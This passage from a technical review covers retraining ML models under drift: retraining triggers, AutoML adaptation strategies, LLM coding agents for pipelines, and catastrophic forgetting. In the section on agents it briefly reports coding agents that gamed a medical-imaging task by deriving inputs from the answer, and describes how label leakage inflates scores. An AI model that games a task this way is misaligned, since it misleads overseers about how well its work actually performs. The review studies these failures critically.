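Simpler triggers did much worse in Dasari's 3,933 experimental runs. Each policy could retrain a simple linear classifier only 5, 10 or 20 times over the whole stream, and a new model took effect only after a delay for training and deployment. The table gives average accuracy after the data began to change, for runs that used synthetic data and kept the model fixed between retrainings.

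| Trigger | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN on errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also had the highest average on real data about network intrusions and loan defaults. It lost only when the data kept switching between two patterns, and the difference was not statistically significant.

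The two alarms failed for opposite reasons. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retraining allowance responding to random variation before the change. ADWIN triggered too rarely, using only 30% of its allowance when the change was gradual. When retraining took longer, the threshold policy's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the policy could not start a new run while another was in progress and so had some of its allowance left when the change came.

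This design favours the schedule in some respects. The abrupt and gradual streams each contained one change, starting halfway through, so a schedule was certain to have about half of its retrainings left at that point. Under a fixed cap, a false alarm also uses up a retraining that the policy may need later. RCCDA's budget refills over time, so an early mistake does less lasting damage. A company that can pay for another retraining is closer to RCCDA's situation.

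A schedule can also fail when retraining takes longer than the interval between scheduled retrainings. In some of Dasari's runs, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but training and deployment took 520. The system therefore skipped every second retraining, and the policy used only half its allowance, without raising an error.

All these results depend on labels arriving promptly. Dasari assumes that each label arrives immediately after the prediction, and expects delays to hurt the alarms more than the schedule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* tested a learned trigger with delayed labels on a stream of flights. Delays of up to ten batches of 200 flights did not reduce its score. However, the underlying model was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on late and punctual flights) of about 51%. Delayed labels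 can do little harm to a model this weak, so the test provides almost no evidence about their effect on fraud detection.

### How much new data to wait for

A pipeline that retrains immediately after an abrupt change has very few examples of the new situation, but waiting keeps a bad model in service. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test called CALIPER for deciding when there are enough examples to retrain. As each new record arrives, CALIPER looks for records similar to the previous one among those received since the drift alarm, and uses what followed them to predict the new record. It repeats the prediction, each time giving more weight to the closest matches. If the accumulated error never rises as that weight increases, and there are enough close matches, CALIPER starts retraining.

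On data from motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, cars and chaotic systems, CALIPER usually came close to the best of three fixed amounts (128, 512 or 2,048 records). No fixed amount worked well on all the data. For one type of neural network, 512 records gave the best result on the chemical plant and the worst on motion capture. The researchers did not compare CALIPER with a calendar schedule. CALIPER also relies on each record helping to predict the next, which is much less true of payments by unrelated customers than of a moving body.

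A team can also avoid the timing problem by updating the model after every labelled example. When Dasari's linear classifier did this, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, and a policy of never retraining worked as well as any schedule. But in Fujiwara and colleagues' tests of neural networks, a small network's mean squared error on motion capture was 412.6 with continual updates and 7.1 when CALIPER chose when to retrain it from scratch. For a larger network on the car data, continual updates were slightly better. A team considering continual updates would have to test them on its own model. In the fraud example, even a continually updated model would learn from payments made a month earlier.

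## Searching for a new pipeline when the data change

An update can keep the pipeline's design and only refit the model, or it can search for a better design. For example, the fraud model could stay the same type of decision-tree model with the same settings, keep its type but use new settings, or be replaced by something quite different, such as a neural network with other input features. AutoML software can automate all three. A wider search is more likely to find a pipeline that suits the new data, but it takes more computation and makes the chosen pipeline's test score less trustworthy.

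### Why old scores can mislead a search

The usual AutoML formula looks for the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss over several splits of one fixed data set. Celik, Singh and Vanschoren (2022), in *Online AutoML*, rewrite it for data that arrive in batches:

$$A^*_{\lambda,t} \in \arg\min_{A \in \mathbf{A}_{OL},\ \lambda \in \Lambda} L\left(A_{\lambda,t},\ \{X_{t-1}, y_{t-1}\},\ \{X_t, y_t\}\right)$$

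At step $t$, each pipeline trains on the previous batch of inputs and labels, and the loss $L$ measures its errors on the current batch. $\mathbf{A}_{OL}$ is the set of pipelines that can learn from a stream. The pipeline with the lowest loss may differ from step to step. The batches stay in chronological order, whereas random splits could train a fraud model on June's payments and test it on March's.

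Many AutoML systems use earlier scores to choose what to try next. Auto-sklearn uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings, then tries settings the model predicts will do well. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (Celik and Vanschoren, 2020) points out that most such techniques assume that earlier evaluations will always represent new data.

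Drift breaks this assumption only if it changes the ranking. If every pipeline's error rate rises by five percentage points, the old winner is still the best choice. But suppose pipeline A's error rate goes from 10% to 20% while pipeline B's goes from 12% to 14%. A had the better score on the old data but is now worse than B. *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) attributes such changes in ranking between algorithm settings to new concepts emerging in a stream.

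The rewritten formula still relies on the latest labelled batch resembling the data the model will receive next. In the fraud example that batch is 30 days old, so a search on day 110 finds the best pipeline for data from day 80.

### Early experiments

*Automated Machine Learning Techniques for Data Streams* (Imbrea, 2021) tested AutoML models without updating them. Auto-sklearn and TPOT each had three minutes to build a model, which then made predictions on a data stream. These models were more accurate than the alternatives at first, but their accuracy fell quickly when the data drifted. Stream learners with built-in drift detectors handled the drift best.

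Madrid, Escalante and colleagues (2019), in *Towards AutoML in the presence of Drift*, added a drift detector to Auto-sklearn, which produces an ensemble, a group of models that vote on each prediction. When the detector found a change in the data, the researchers either replaced the whole ensemble, using all the data received so far, or kept its models and changed only the weight of each vote. On a stream of poker hands, accuracy was 68% with no updates, 77% with new weights and 90% with replacement. Changing the weights was at least about five times faster than replacing the ensemble.

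On an artificial stream in which the correct answers suddenly reversed, reweighting the ensemble made no difference because every model in it had learned the old rule. Replacement raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. But an automatic rule that always replaced the model would have done serious damage on one data set of users' clicks, where replacement cut the score for ranking cases from 0.30 to 0.09, while reweighting the old models on the latest batch raised it to 0.45.

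### Six adaptation strategies

Celik and Vanschoren's study compared six strategies, including a baseline that never updates.

| Strategy | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | Never | Keeps the first model |
| Detect and increment | After a drift alarm | Continues training the existing models on recent data |
| Detect and retrain | After a drift alarm | Trains the same pipelines from scratch on recent data |
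| Detect and warm-start | After a drift alarm | Searches again, starting from the best earlier pipelines |
| Detect and restart | After a drift alarm | Searches again from scratch |
| Periodic restart | At fixed intervals | Searches again from scratch |

The researchers added these strategies to Auto-sklearn, GAMA and H2O, and gave each search up to an hour. They used four real data streams (flight delays, electricity prices, film plots and vehicle sensors) and 15 artificial ones. Most strategies received the data in batches of 1,000 and trained on the latest three batches. The drift detector, EDDM, raised an alarm when a model's errors came closer together than usual.

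After a large abrupt change, the train-once models never recovered. GAMA recovered fastest, either by retraining its old pipelines or by using them to start a new search. Searching from scratch also worked for GAMA and Auto-sklearn, but took a little longer. A warm start did not help Auto-sklearn, probably because the old results misled its Bayesian optimisation. H2O recovered only with a warm start in which old and new pipelines voted together. Celik and Vanschoren suspect that the linear model H2O normally uses to combine its pipelines had overfitted.

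Gradual change was easier to handle without a new search. For GAMA and Auto-sklearn, retraining the old pipelines worked about as well as restarting the search. Incremental training, which had done badly after the abrupt change, worked well with all three systems. When the stream contained both abrupt and gradual change, restarting the search after each alarm gave the best results overall.

Results on the real streams were less consistent. On flight delays, where drift was frequent, keeping the original design was clearly worse than searching again. On electricity prices, a much smaller data set, a new search often made Auto-sklearn and H2O less accurate. The vehicle data triggered few alarms, so the strategies that relied on alarms gave similar results. Blast, an existing stream learner that switches to whichever of its models did best in the previous window, beat all the AutoML systems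 on electricity prices. It also did particularly well on flights, but not on the vehicle data.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Periodic restart used batches of about 20,000 examples because searching every 1,000 would have taken too much computation, so its results do not fairly compare searching on a schedule with searching when a change is detected. One analysis also describes "detect and retrain" as redesigning the pipeline, although the study defines it as keeping the old design. The reported advantage therefore supports training from scratch over incremental training, not searching for a new pipeline.

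Restarting also has a side effect that may matter more for a self-updating pipeline. New searches changed the model's performance more sharply, which set off the drift detector more often and led to further searches. An operator would need to limit how often the system can search, or the updates could keep triggering each other. Shorter searches reduce the computation this takes, and cutting the time budget from an hour to a minute lowered accuracy only slightly on most streams. The loss was more noticeable on the film-plot and vehicle-sensor streams, which have many features.

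### How Online AutoML works

The systems in that study searched among algorithms designed for fixed data sets. Online AutoML searches among stream learners, which go on adapting between searches. Its options include several ensembles and a decision tree that replaces outdated branches, together with preprocessing steps such as rescaling the inputs. It works as follows:

1. The system collects the first 5,000 labelled examples and searches for up to ten minutes. The best pipeline goes into service.
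2. The pipeline makes a prediction for each new example. When the label arrives, the system updates the running accuracy and the drift detector, and the pipeline trains on the example.
3. After a drift alarm, or after 50,000 examples without a new pipeline, the system searches again using the latest 5,000 examples.
4. The system decides which pipeline, or group of pipelines, to use next.

The three versions of Online AutoML differ at the last step. Basic always installs the new pipeline and discards the old one. Ensemble keeps several earlier winners and combines their predictions in an equally weighted vote. It compares this vote with the new pipeline on the latest 5,000 examples and installs whichever scores better. Model Store also keeps earlier winners, but compares them individually and installs the best one. If an old pattern returns, Model Store can bring back a pipeline that has already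 learned it.

These comparisons favour the new pipeline, because the search has just selected it for its score on the same 5,000 examples. Even so, in two of the three streams that Celik and colleagues examined, the Ensemble version soon switched to the combined vote of the older pipelines, which Basic would have discarded.

The researchers compared Online AutoML with two stream learners, Leveraging Bagging and the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, and with ChaCha, which tunes the settings of one type of learner while it is in use. The test used three real and three artificial streams. The Ensemble version of Online AutoML was the most accurate on flight delays, tied with ChaCha on vehicle sensors, and narrowly beat the Hoeffding tree on artificial data with mixed drift. After an abrupt change, it was about as accurate as the Hoeffding tree. ChaCha was the most accurate under gradual drift. On electricity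 prices, the versions that kept old pipelines did better than the rest.

The stream learners ran with default settings, so some of Online AutoML's advantage may come from initial tuning rather than later searches. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the first pipeline throughout the mixed-drift stream. This fixed pipeline fell behind the versions that searched again, but the sudden change midway hurt it less than it hurt Basic.

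They also tried different search methods. Random search samples pipelines at random. Successive halving tries many pipelines briefly, drops the worst and gives the rest more resources. Successive halving was slightly better on the streams with abrupt changes, while evolutionary search, GAMA's method, was better under gradual drift. These differences were small compared with those between Basic, Ensemble and Model Store.

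A fraud team could not simply copy these settings, because if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 5,000 examples contain only ten frauds on average, far too few to rank hundreds of pipelines.

### What newer comparisons found

Later systems search more continuously. *ASML* (Verma, Bifet and colleagues, 2024) keeps testing variations on the current best pipeline, along with random alternatives, and combines the best ones in an ensemble. Verma and colleagues reported that it beat existing online AutoML and leading stream learners on several data sets. *ASML-REG* (2025) extended the approach to predicting numbers. Another system, EvoAutoML, evolves a population of pipelines as the data arrive.

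A broader test two years later was less favourable to ASML. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) ran 16 methods on nine streams in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*. Four of the researchers had also developed ASML, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. The table gives some of the results, with ranks averaged over the nine streams.

| Method | Type | Mean accuracy | Mean rank | Time per example |
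|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM with recent examples | Pretrained model | 86.9% | 1.11 | 167 ms |
| EvoAutoML | Pipeline search | 81.0% | 7.67 | 36.7 ms |
| Adaptive Random Forest | Stream ensemble | 79.1% | 8.00 | 6.3 ms |
| Streaming Random Patches | Stream ensemble | 80.3% | 8.11 | 8.5 ms |
| ASML | Pipeline search | 76.3% | 10.67 | 4.6 ms |
| Online AutoML | Pipeline search | 76.3% | 11.22 | 3.4 ms |

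Two standard ensembles that do no pipeline search beat both ASML and Online AutoML. EvoAutoML ranked slightly above the ensembles but took four to six times as long per example. A team considering a search system should first check whether it beats one of these ensembles on the team's own data.

TabFM avoids the search. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that its developers trained once on many artificial tables. To make a prediction, it takes a set of labelled examples and the new case as input, and its weights stay the same. Adapting to drift only requires replacing the stored examples, and keeping the most recent ones worked about as well as more elaborate selection methods. TabFM had the highest average accuracy at every label delay tested, although delay reduced its accuracy about as much as it did for the strongest ensembles.

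At 167 milliseconds each, the fraud model's million payments a day would take 46 hours of computing, unless the system processed them in groups. Choosing examples is also harder, because a store of the latest 1,000 labelled payments would hold so few frauds that the team would probably have to keep frauds for longer than genuine payments.

### How much to change in one update

Refitting the same pipeline takes one training run. Retuning it takes a run for each combination of settings tried, perhaps 50, and searching the whole space of pipelines may take hundreds. The exact amount of computation depends on the algorithms, and successive halving can reduce it by stopping many of the runs early.

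The risks also grow with the size of the change. A refitted model's design may no longer suit the data, as happened with flight delays. But its speed, memory use and range of scores are likely to resemble the current model's, so the surrounding systems will probably still work. New settings can change all of these somewhat. A new algorithm may need different hardware or produce scores on a different scale, which would invalidate the fraud team's review threshold.

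Retuning is a sensible compromise if the right settings change more often than the right algorithm. *Constrained Hyperparameter Optimization for Streaming Data* (2026) notes that work on tuning settings online is much more recent than work on selecting algorithms. A team can also keep the search space small. For network data, *Towards Zero Touch Networks* (2025) proposes choosing between two stream ensembles and tuning their settings by successive halving.

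Another approach is to start with the smallest change and go further only if it fails. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) proposes this for mobile networks. The system first recalibrates its input scaling, then fine-tunes the model on recent data, then switches to another stored model, and then falls back on fixed rules. The experiment only simulated the drift alarm, so it did not test whether the system would start this sequence at the right time.

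Working through the steps one at a time is slow when labels arrive late. If refitting a fraud model does not solve the problem, the team starts to find out 30 days later. It would be quicker to prepare a refitted model and one from a new pipeline search at the same time, then test both on the same recent labelled payments.

### How a wide search finds lucky winners

A test score is partly luck, and a search picks the highest score. The more pipelines it tries, the luckier the winner is likely to be. For example, suppose the fraud team again tests on 100,000 payments with 200 frauds, and every pipeline in the search would catch 75% of frauds in the long run. On this test, a single pipeline will catch 150 on average, with a standard deviation of

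$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 6.1$$

If the pipelines' results are independent, the best of 10 will catch about 159 frauds, the best of 100 about 165, and the best of 1,000 about 169. The last pipeline seems to catch almost 85% of frauds, but on new payments it will catch 75%, like all the others.

Testing many candidates can lead a pipeline to replace a good model with a worse one. Suppose the current model has a true detection rate of 77.5% and catches exactly that share in a test, or 155 of 200 frauds. A refitted candidate with a true rate of 75% has slightly less than a one-in-five chance of scoring higher on that test. If the pipeline tries 100 such candidates, at least one is almost certain to score higher.

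In practice, pipelines tend to miss many of the same frauds, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is smaller. If the correlation between any two pipelines' scores were 0.75, the expected inflation would be half as large, and the best of 100 would catch about 158 frauds. Real pipelines also differ in quality, so a wide search may find one that is truly better, but its score will still tend to exaggerate the improvement.

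Drift makes this problem worse because the team wants to choose a pipeline using only data from after the change, which leaves fewer examples and makes the scores noisier. The remedy is to test the chosen pipeline on labelled data that the search has not used, with a statistical safeguard if the team tests on that data repeatedly.

### Agents that write the pipeline

Conventional AutoML chooses from algorithms and settings that people have listed in advance. Agents based on large language models can write new code, run it, read the results and revise it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, describe the usual form of this search as

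$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} h(m)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains all valid programs and $h$ is the score on a validation set. This is close to the original AutoML problem, with a vastly larger search space and the same fixed data.

The standard test is MLE-Bench, which OpenAI built from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. As *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) explains, an agent receives a task description, a data set and access to a validation server, and must do everything from preparing the data to making the final predictions. It earns a medal if its score reaches the competition's threshold. *Praxist* (2026) reports that the hardest tier contains 15 tasks, each of which would take a person more than ten hours.

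Pro² Agent won medals on 70.7% of the tasks within 24 hours and 76.0% within 48, the highest rate reported on the full benchmark. It keeps a list of problems that may be limiting performance, with possible solutions to each and a confidence $b$ between 0 and 1 for each solution. It ranks the solutions by $b/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of times it has worked on that problem. A solution with confidence 0.8 for a problem it has worked on three times scores 0.2, so it tries a solution with confidence 0.3 for a new problem first. The agent normally changes one thing at a time, keeps the change if the score improves by a target amount, and otherwise restores the earlier code.

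*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports at least one medal on 54 of the 75 tasks (72%), but this figure uses the best result from three runs, so it is not comparable with a single-run success rate.

Agents can also get good scores by changing the task. In *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (2026), coding agents had to build models that reconstruct medical scans from raw scanner measurements. Some made the task easier by generating the model's input from the finished scan instead of using the raw measurements. In the fraud example, an agent might use a field that investigators fill in only after confirming a fraud. The model would do very well on past payments and fail on live ones, where the field is still empty. Chen and colleagues keep the correct answers for the validation data outside the agent's working environment so the agent can't read them or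 grade itself. This would not stop an agent from using the investigators' field, because that field is part of the input data.

Researchers have done little testing of these agents on changing data. MLE-Bench ends when the agent submits its predictions, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would notice drift months later or choose a suitable response. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) is closer to production work. Agents change real code repositories, including monitoring systems and release checks, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. These tests can catch an alarm threshold that does nothing, but they don't follow a deployed model through a long period of drift. Pioneer Agent addresses failures after deployment, but for language models.

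*KC-Agent* (2026) is a more direct attempt. Its agent maintains models as data drift, using small, reversible changes and a memory of earlier repairs. The paper reports better performance on five data sets, a 91% computational speedup, and a theoretical guarantee of steady improvement under drift. But Deng's proof implies that when labels arrive late, no such guarantee can cover current performance without a further assumption. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) found that drift detection was often reactive and that retraining and rollback still required extensive manual oversight.

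## Learning from new data without losing old abilities

A pipeline chosen because it works well on recent data may fail on cases missing from those data. Training a neural network further on recent data can even erase abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Most remedies require something a company may not have, such as the old data or a reliable way to tell which old knowledge is still correct.

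### How new training overwrites old abilities

A model with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the bank's fraud model has learned its home customers' payments (the old task) and now has to learn those of the foreign bank it bought (the new task). Let the two losses be

$$L_{\text{old}} = (w_1 - 1)^2 + 0.01\,w_2^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{new}} = (w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$$

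Training starts at $(1, 0)$, which solves the old task perfectly. The old task depends much more on $w_1$ than on $w_2$, since moving $w_1$ by 1 from there adds 1 to the old-task loss, while moving $w_2$ by 1 adds only 0.01. The new task requires only that the two weights add up to 3.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the current loss. Both weights affect the new-task loss equally, so they rise by the same amount until they reach $(2, 1)$. This solves the new task but raises the old-task loss from 0 to 1.01, almost entirely because $w_1$ has moved. The new data contain no information about how much $w_1$ mattered for the home customers.

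Dividing each weight's move by its importance to the old task gives a much better result. Since $w_1$ is 100 times as important as $w_2$, $w_2$ moves 100 times as far, and training ends near $(1.02, 1.98)$. Shrinking both moves equally doesn't work, because training then has to stop early to keep the old-task loss as low.

| Method | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
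| No training on the new task | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Plain gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.01 | 0 |
| Both weights held back equally | (1.2, 0.2) | 0.04 | 2.56 |
| Moves weighted by importance | (1.02, 1.98) | 0.04 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that large networks can usually avoid forgetting in a similar way. Many different weight settings perform equally well, so one that solves the new task probably lies close to the one that solved the old task. This can't help if the tasks contradict each other. Once the gang starts using small gift card purchases, no model can follow both the old rule that such purchases are genuine and the new rule that half are fraudulent, unless some other feature separates the two periods.

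### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Researchers usually measure forgetting on a series of $T$ tasks. After the model has trained on task $j$, they test it on task $i$ and record the accuracy $a_{j,i}$. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use the two standard summaries, average accuracy and backward transfer:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i} \qquad\qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

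Average accuracy is the final model's mean score over all tasks. Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier task since the model finished training on it, so a negative number means forgetting. Both measures cover only tasks for which the pipeline has kept labelled test data.

For the fraud model, the share of frauds caught would be a better score than accuracy, and the same formulas apply. Suppose the bank trains the model on three countries in turn. The model catches 80% of frauds in the first country right after training there, but only 62% after training on all three. The second country's score falls from 78% to 74%, and the third country's is 76%. The average final score is 70.7%, and backward transfer is −11 percentage points.

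A model that has learned very little can still have a good backward transfer score. In one of Janetzky and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, gradient projection memory had a backward transfer of +1.3 points, compared with −9.3 for ordinary training. But its average accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 82.2% for ordinary training, because the method protected old knowledge so strictly that it interfered with new learning.

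The severity of forgetting also depends on whether new tasks introduce new labels. In that digit test, every task used the same labels. When each task introduced new ones instead, ordinary training's backward transfer fell to −39.3 points. On small photographs, it was −10.6 with the same labels and −71.4 with new ones. Fraud detection is closer to the milder case, since its labels are always "fraud" and "genuine". The order of the tasks matters too. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in industrial images, found that performance depended on the structure of the task stream as well as the design of the detector.

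### Retraining on all the data

Training a new model from scratch on old and new data together avoids the forgetting that comes from learning tasks one after another, because every update is based on both. In the two-weight example, minimizing the sum of the losses gives weights of about $(1.02, 1.96)$, with a loss of 0.04 on the old task and almost zero on the new one.

This is often practical for a model like the bank's. If each payment record takes up one kilobyte, a million payments a day add up to 365 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. But besides storage, Regol and colleagues count the costs of computing, energy, cleaning the data, and the time of the experts who deploy and maintain the model.

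In other cases the old data are unavailable. A privacy rule may require a bank to delete old records, or a supplier may sell a trained model without its training data. A company that adapts a language model usually has no access to the original training text, and could not afford to repeat the training if it did.

Keeping all the data can also make a model slow to adapt to real concept drift. Suppose the fraud team retrains on day 110, using a year of labelled payments that ends with the first ten days of the gang's activity. The data include 35,500 small gift card purchases from before the gang arrived, almost all genuine, and 2,000 from the ten days since, half of them fraudulent. Only 2.7% of these purchases are fraudulent, although the current rate is about 50%. With a 90-day window the share would be 10%, which is still too low but closer to the current rate.

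The team could give recent examples more weight, but doing this for every payment would also make the model worse at catching old tricks that might return. The team would do better to keep the old fraud examples and give less weight to the outdated gift card purchases. A pipeline can't do this automatically unless it can tell which old examples are still correct. A high test score on last year's gift card purchases would then suggest that the model had failed to adapt.

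### Replay

Replay stores a sample of old examples and mixes them into each round of training on new data. It approximates full retraining with less compute, but can protect only the abilities that the sample covers.

Because frauds are so rare, the bank could keep every one instead of sampling at random. A year's worth would be 730,000 records, fewer than the payments it processes in one day. It would then add a sample of genuine payments and correct for the inflated share of fraud. Without that correction, a model trained on data in which half the payments are fraudulent would give fraud probabilities that are far too high.

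Replaying a small sample of old data does not guarantee that a model will keep its old abilities. Janetzky and colleagues tested replay with small stores of images. When each task introduced new digits, replay raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 68.6%. On photographs from ten classes, accuracy was 21.1% with replay, 15.9% with ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In the digit test with shared labels, replay made forgetting worse, with backward transfer of −16.1 points instead of −9.3.

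Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to remember a long series of video games, but a much smaller one for a bank with small records and a moderate number of fraud tricks. Replay also requires permission to keep the examples, so the bank can't use it for records it has to delete.

### Protecting the important weights

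Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, uses the idea of weighting each move by its importance. While the old data are still available, it estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. It then trains on the new task with a penalty for moving the important weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{\text{old},i}\right)^2$$

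Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta^*_{\text{old},i}$ is its value after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. $F_i$ is the weight's importance, computed from the Fisher information, which equals the curvature of the old task's loss near a trained solution. The pipeline has to store the old weights and one importance value for each, but it can delete the old records.

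In the two-weight example, $F_1 = 2$ and $F_2 = 0.02$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty equals the old-task loss, so EWC gives the same result as training on both tasks together. With $\lambda = 100$, $w_1$ hardly moves and $w_2$ rises only to about 1. The sum of the weights therefore moves only about halfway to the required 3, and the new-task loss is still 0.99.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*,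 confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning new tasks.

The original paper also tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, with human-level play in each game worth one point. Without EWC, the total stayed below one point, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. Besides the EWC penalty, these agents had a component that recognised which game was on the screen, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few weights reserved for each game.

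EWC can fail because its formula is an approximation. The curvature describes the old loss near the old solution and may be badly wrong further away. EWC also rates the importance of each weight separately. If the old task depended only on the difference $w_1 - w_2$, both weights could rise by the same amount without affecting that task, but EWC would rate both as important and penalize the change. In Janetzky and colleagues' test with new digits in each task, EWC reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but average accuracy was also lower, at 40.7% compared with 50.3%.

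### Copying the old model's answers, or freezing its weights

Another approach, distillation, protects the model's outputs instead of its weights by training the updated model to imitate the old one. In Learning without Forgetting, the version that Janetzky and colleagues tested, the pipeline runs new inputs through the old model and penalizes the updated model for giving different answers. This requires a copy of the old model but no old data.

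Distillation works best when the new inputs resemble the old ones. If the foreign customers rarely buy train tickets, training the new model to imitate the old one on their payments does little to preserve the ability to detect ticket fraud. In the tests with shared labels, distillation improved backward transfer from −10.6 to −4.2 points on the photographs but worsened it from −9.3 to −12.8 on the digits. Distillation can also preserve mistakes. The old fraud model would rate the gang's gift card purchases as genuine, and the penalty would push the new model to do the same.

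With adapters, the pipeline freezes the original network's weights and trains a small additional module for each new task. The original network still gives exactly the same answers as before when it runs without a module, but the system has to store and maintain a growing collection of modules and choose which one to use.

The bank could easily choose a module by the country where it issued the card. Choosing among modules for different fraud tricks would be harder, because the bank does not know in advance which trick a thief is using. Training one adapter repeatedly on everything would avoid this choice, but later training could overwrite what the adapter learned earlier.

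### Results from factories

Factories have strong reasons to look for alternatives to full retraining. Their products and machines change often, and Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues write in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) that data volume, governance rules and system constraints often make it infeasible to store historical data for retraining. They test a method called ReCL at Bosch, the German engineering company.

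ReCL reconstructs old training examples from the model's weights. It relies on a mathematical result that, after enough training, the weights of certain networks are approximately a weighted sum of the gradients for individual training examples. ReCL starts with random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients add up to the model's weights. It then mixes these reconstructed inputs with the new data, as in replay.

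The 2024 version of the study compared ordinary training and six existing remedies, each with and without ReCL. When each task introduced new digits, adding ReCL to ordinary training raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 73.2% and improved backward transfer from −39.3 to −14.5 points. This combination was more accurate than replay with real stored examples. On the photographs, accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 20.2%. ReCL did not work when the network saw each example only once, but it began to help after two passes through the data. The researchers describe the extra computation as relatively small with the default settings, while tuning the reconstruction required much more.

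The 2026 version adds a public industrial data set and two tests at Bosch. One test covers predictive maintenance (estimating when a machine will need attention) in a high-volume precision machining process, and the other uses streaming data from machines. Janetzky and colleagues report large performance gains in both. These results are better evidence for industrial use than any result on handwritten digits. But the comparisons in the 2024 version did not include retraining on all the old data, so they can't be used to tell how much accuracy a factory loses by not keeping its old data.

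ReCL also raises a privacy concern, because its first step is what the researchers call a dataset reconstruction attack. If a pipeline can recover training examples from a model, anyone else who obtains the weights might be able to do the same, so deleting the original records may not be enough to protect the people in them.

A project on forecasting industrial electricity demand has a similar gap in its comparisons. HKHLR, a high-performance computing centre in the German state of Hesse, reports that the project ran 260 experiments and that continual-learning methods consistently predicted demand better than a model that never changed and one retrained only on new data. Neither baseline was retrained on the old and new data together, so a company that can keep its records should still test full retraining before choosing a more complicated method.

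### Forgetting in language models

Full retraining is rarely an option for large language models, so developers usually fine-tune them, continuing their training on a smaller set of examples. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, raised a model's mathematics score from 40.6% to 65.0%. But the model then failed to follow instructions about the format of its answers, which can make even a correct answer useless to the software that receives it.

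Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers, then makes the ones that score well more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this method with supervised fine-tuning by training a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning led to substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

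They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers from those of the original. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new task's inputs $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities for each possible answer and $\pi$ gives the fine-tuned model's. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. Calculating it requires no old data, so a pipeline could monitor it during training. But with 29% of the variation unexplained, it can't replace tests of the old abilities that matter most.

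The small experiment also showed that supervised training can limit forgetting if the labels are chosen well. The network had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct labels caused a lot of forgetting. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports part of this explanation with a mathematical analysis of a simple classifier, which shows that correct examples can still cause forgetting if training also makes the model copy their style.

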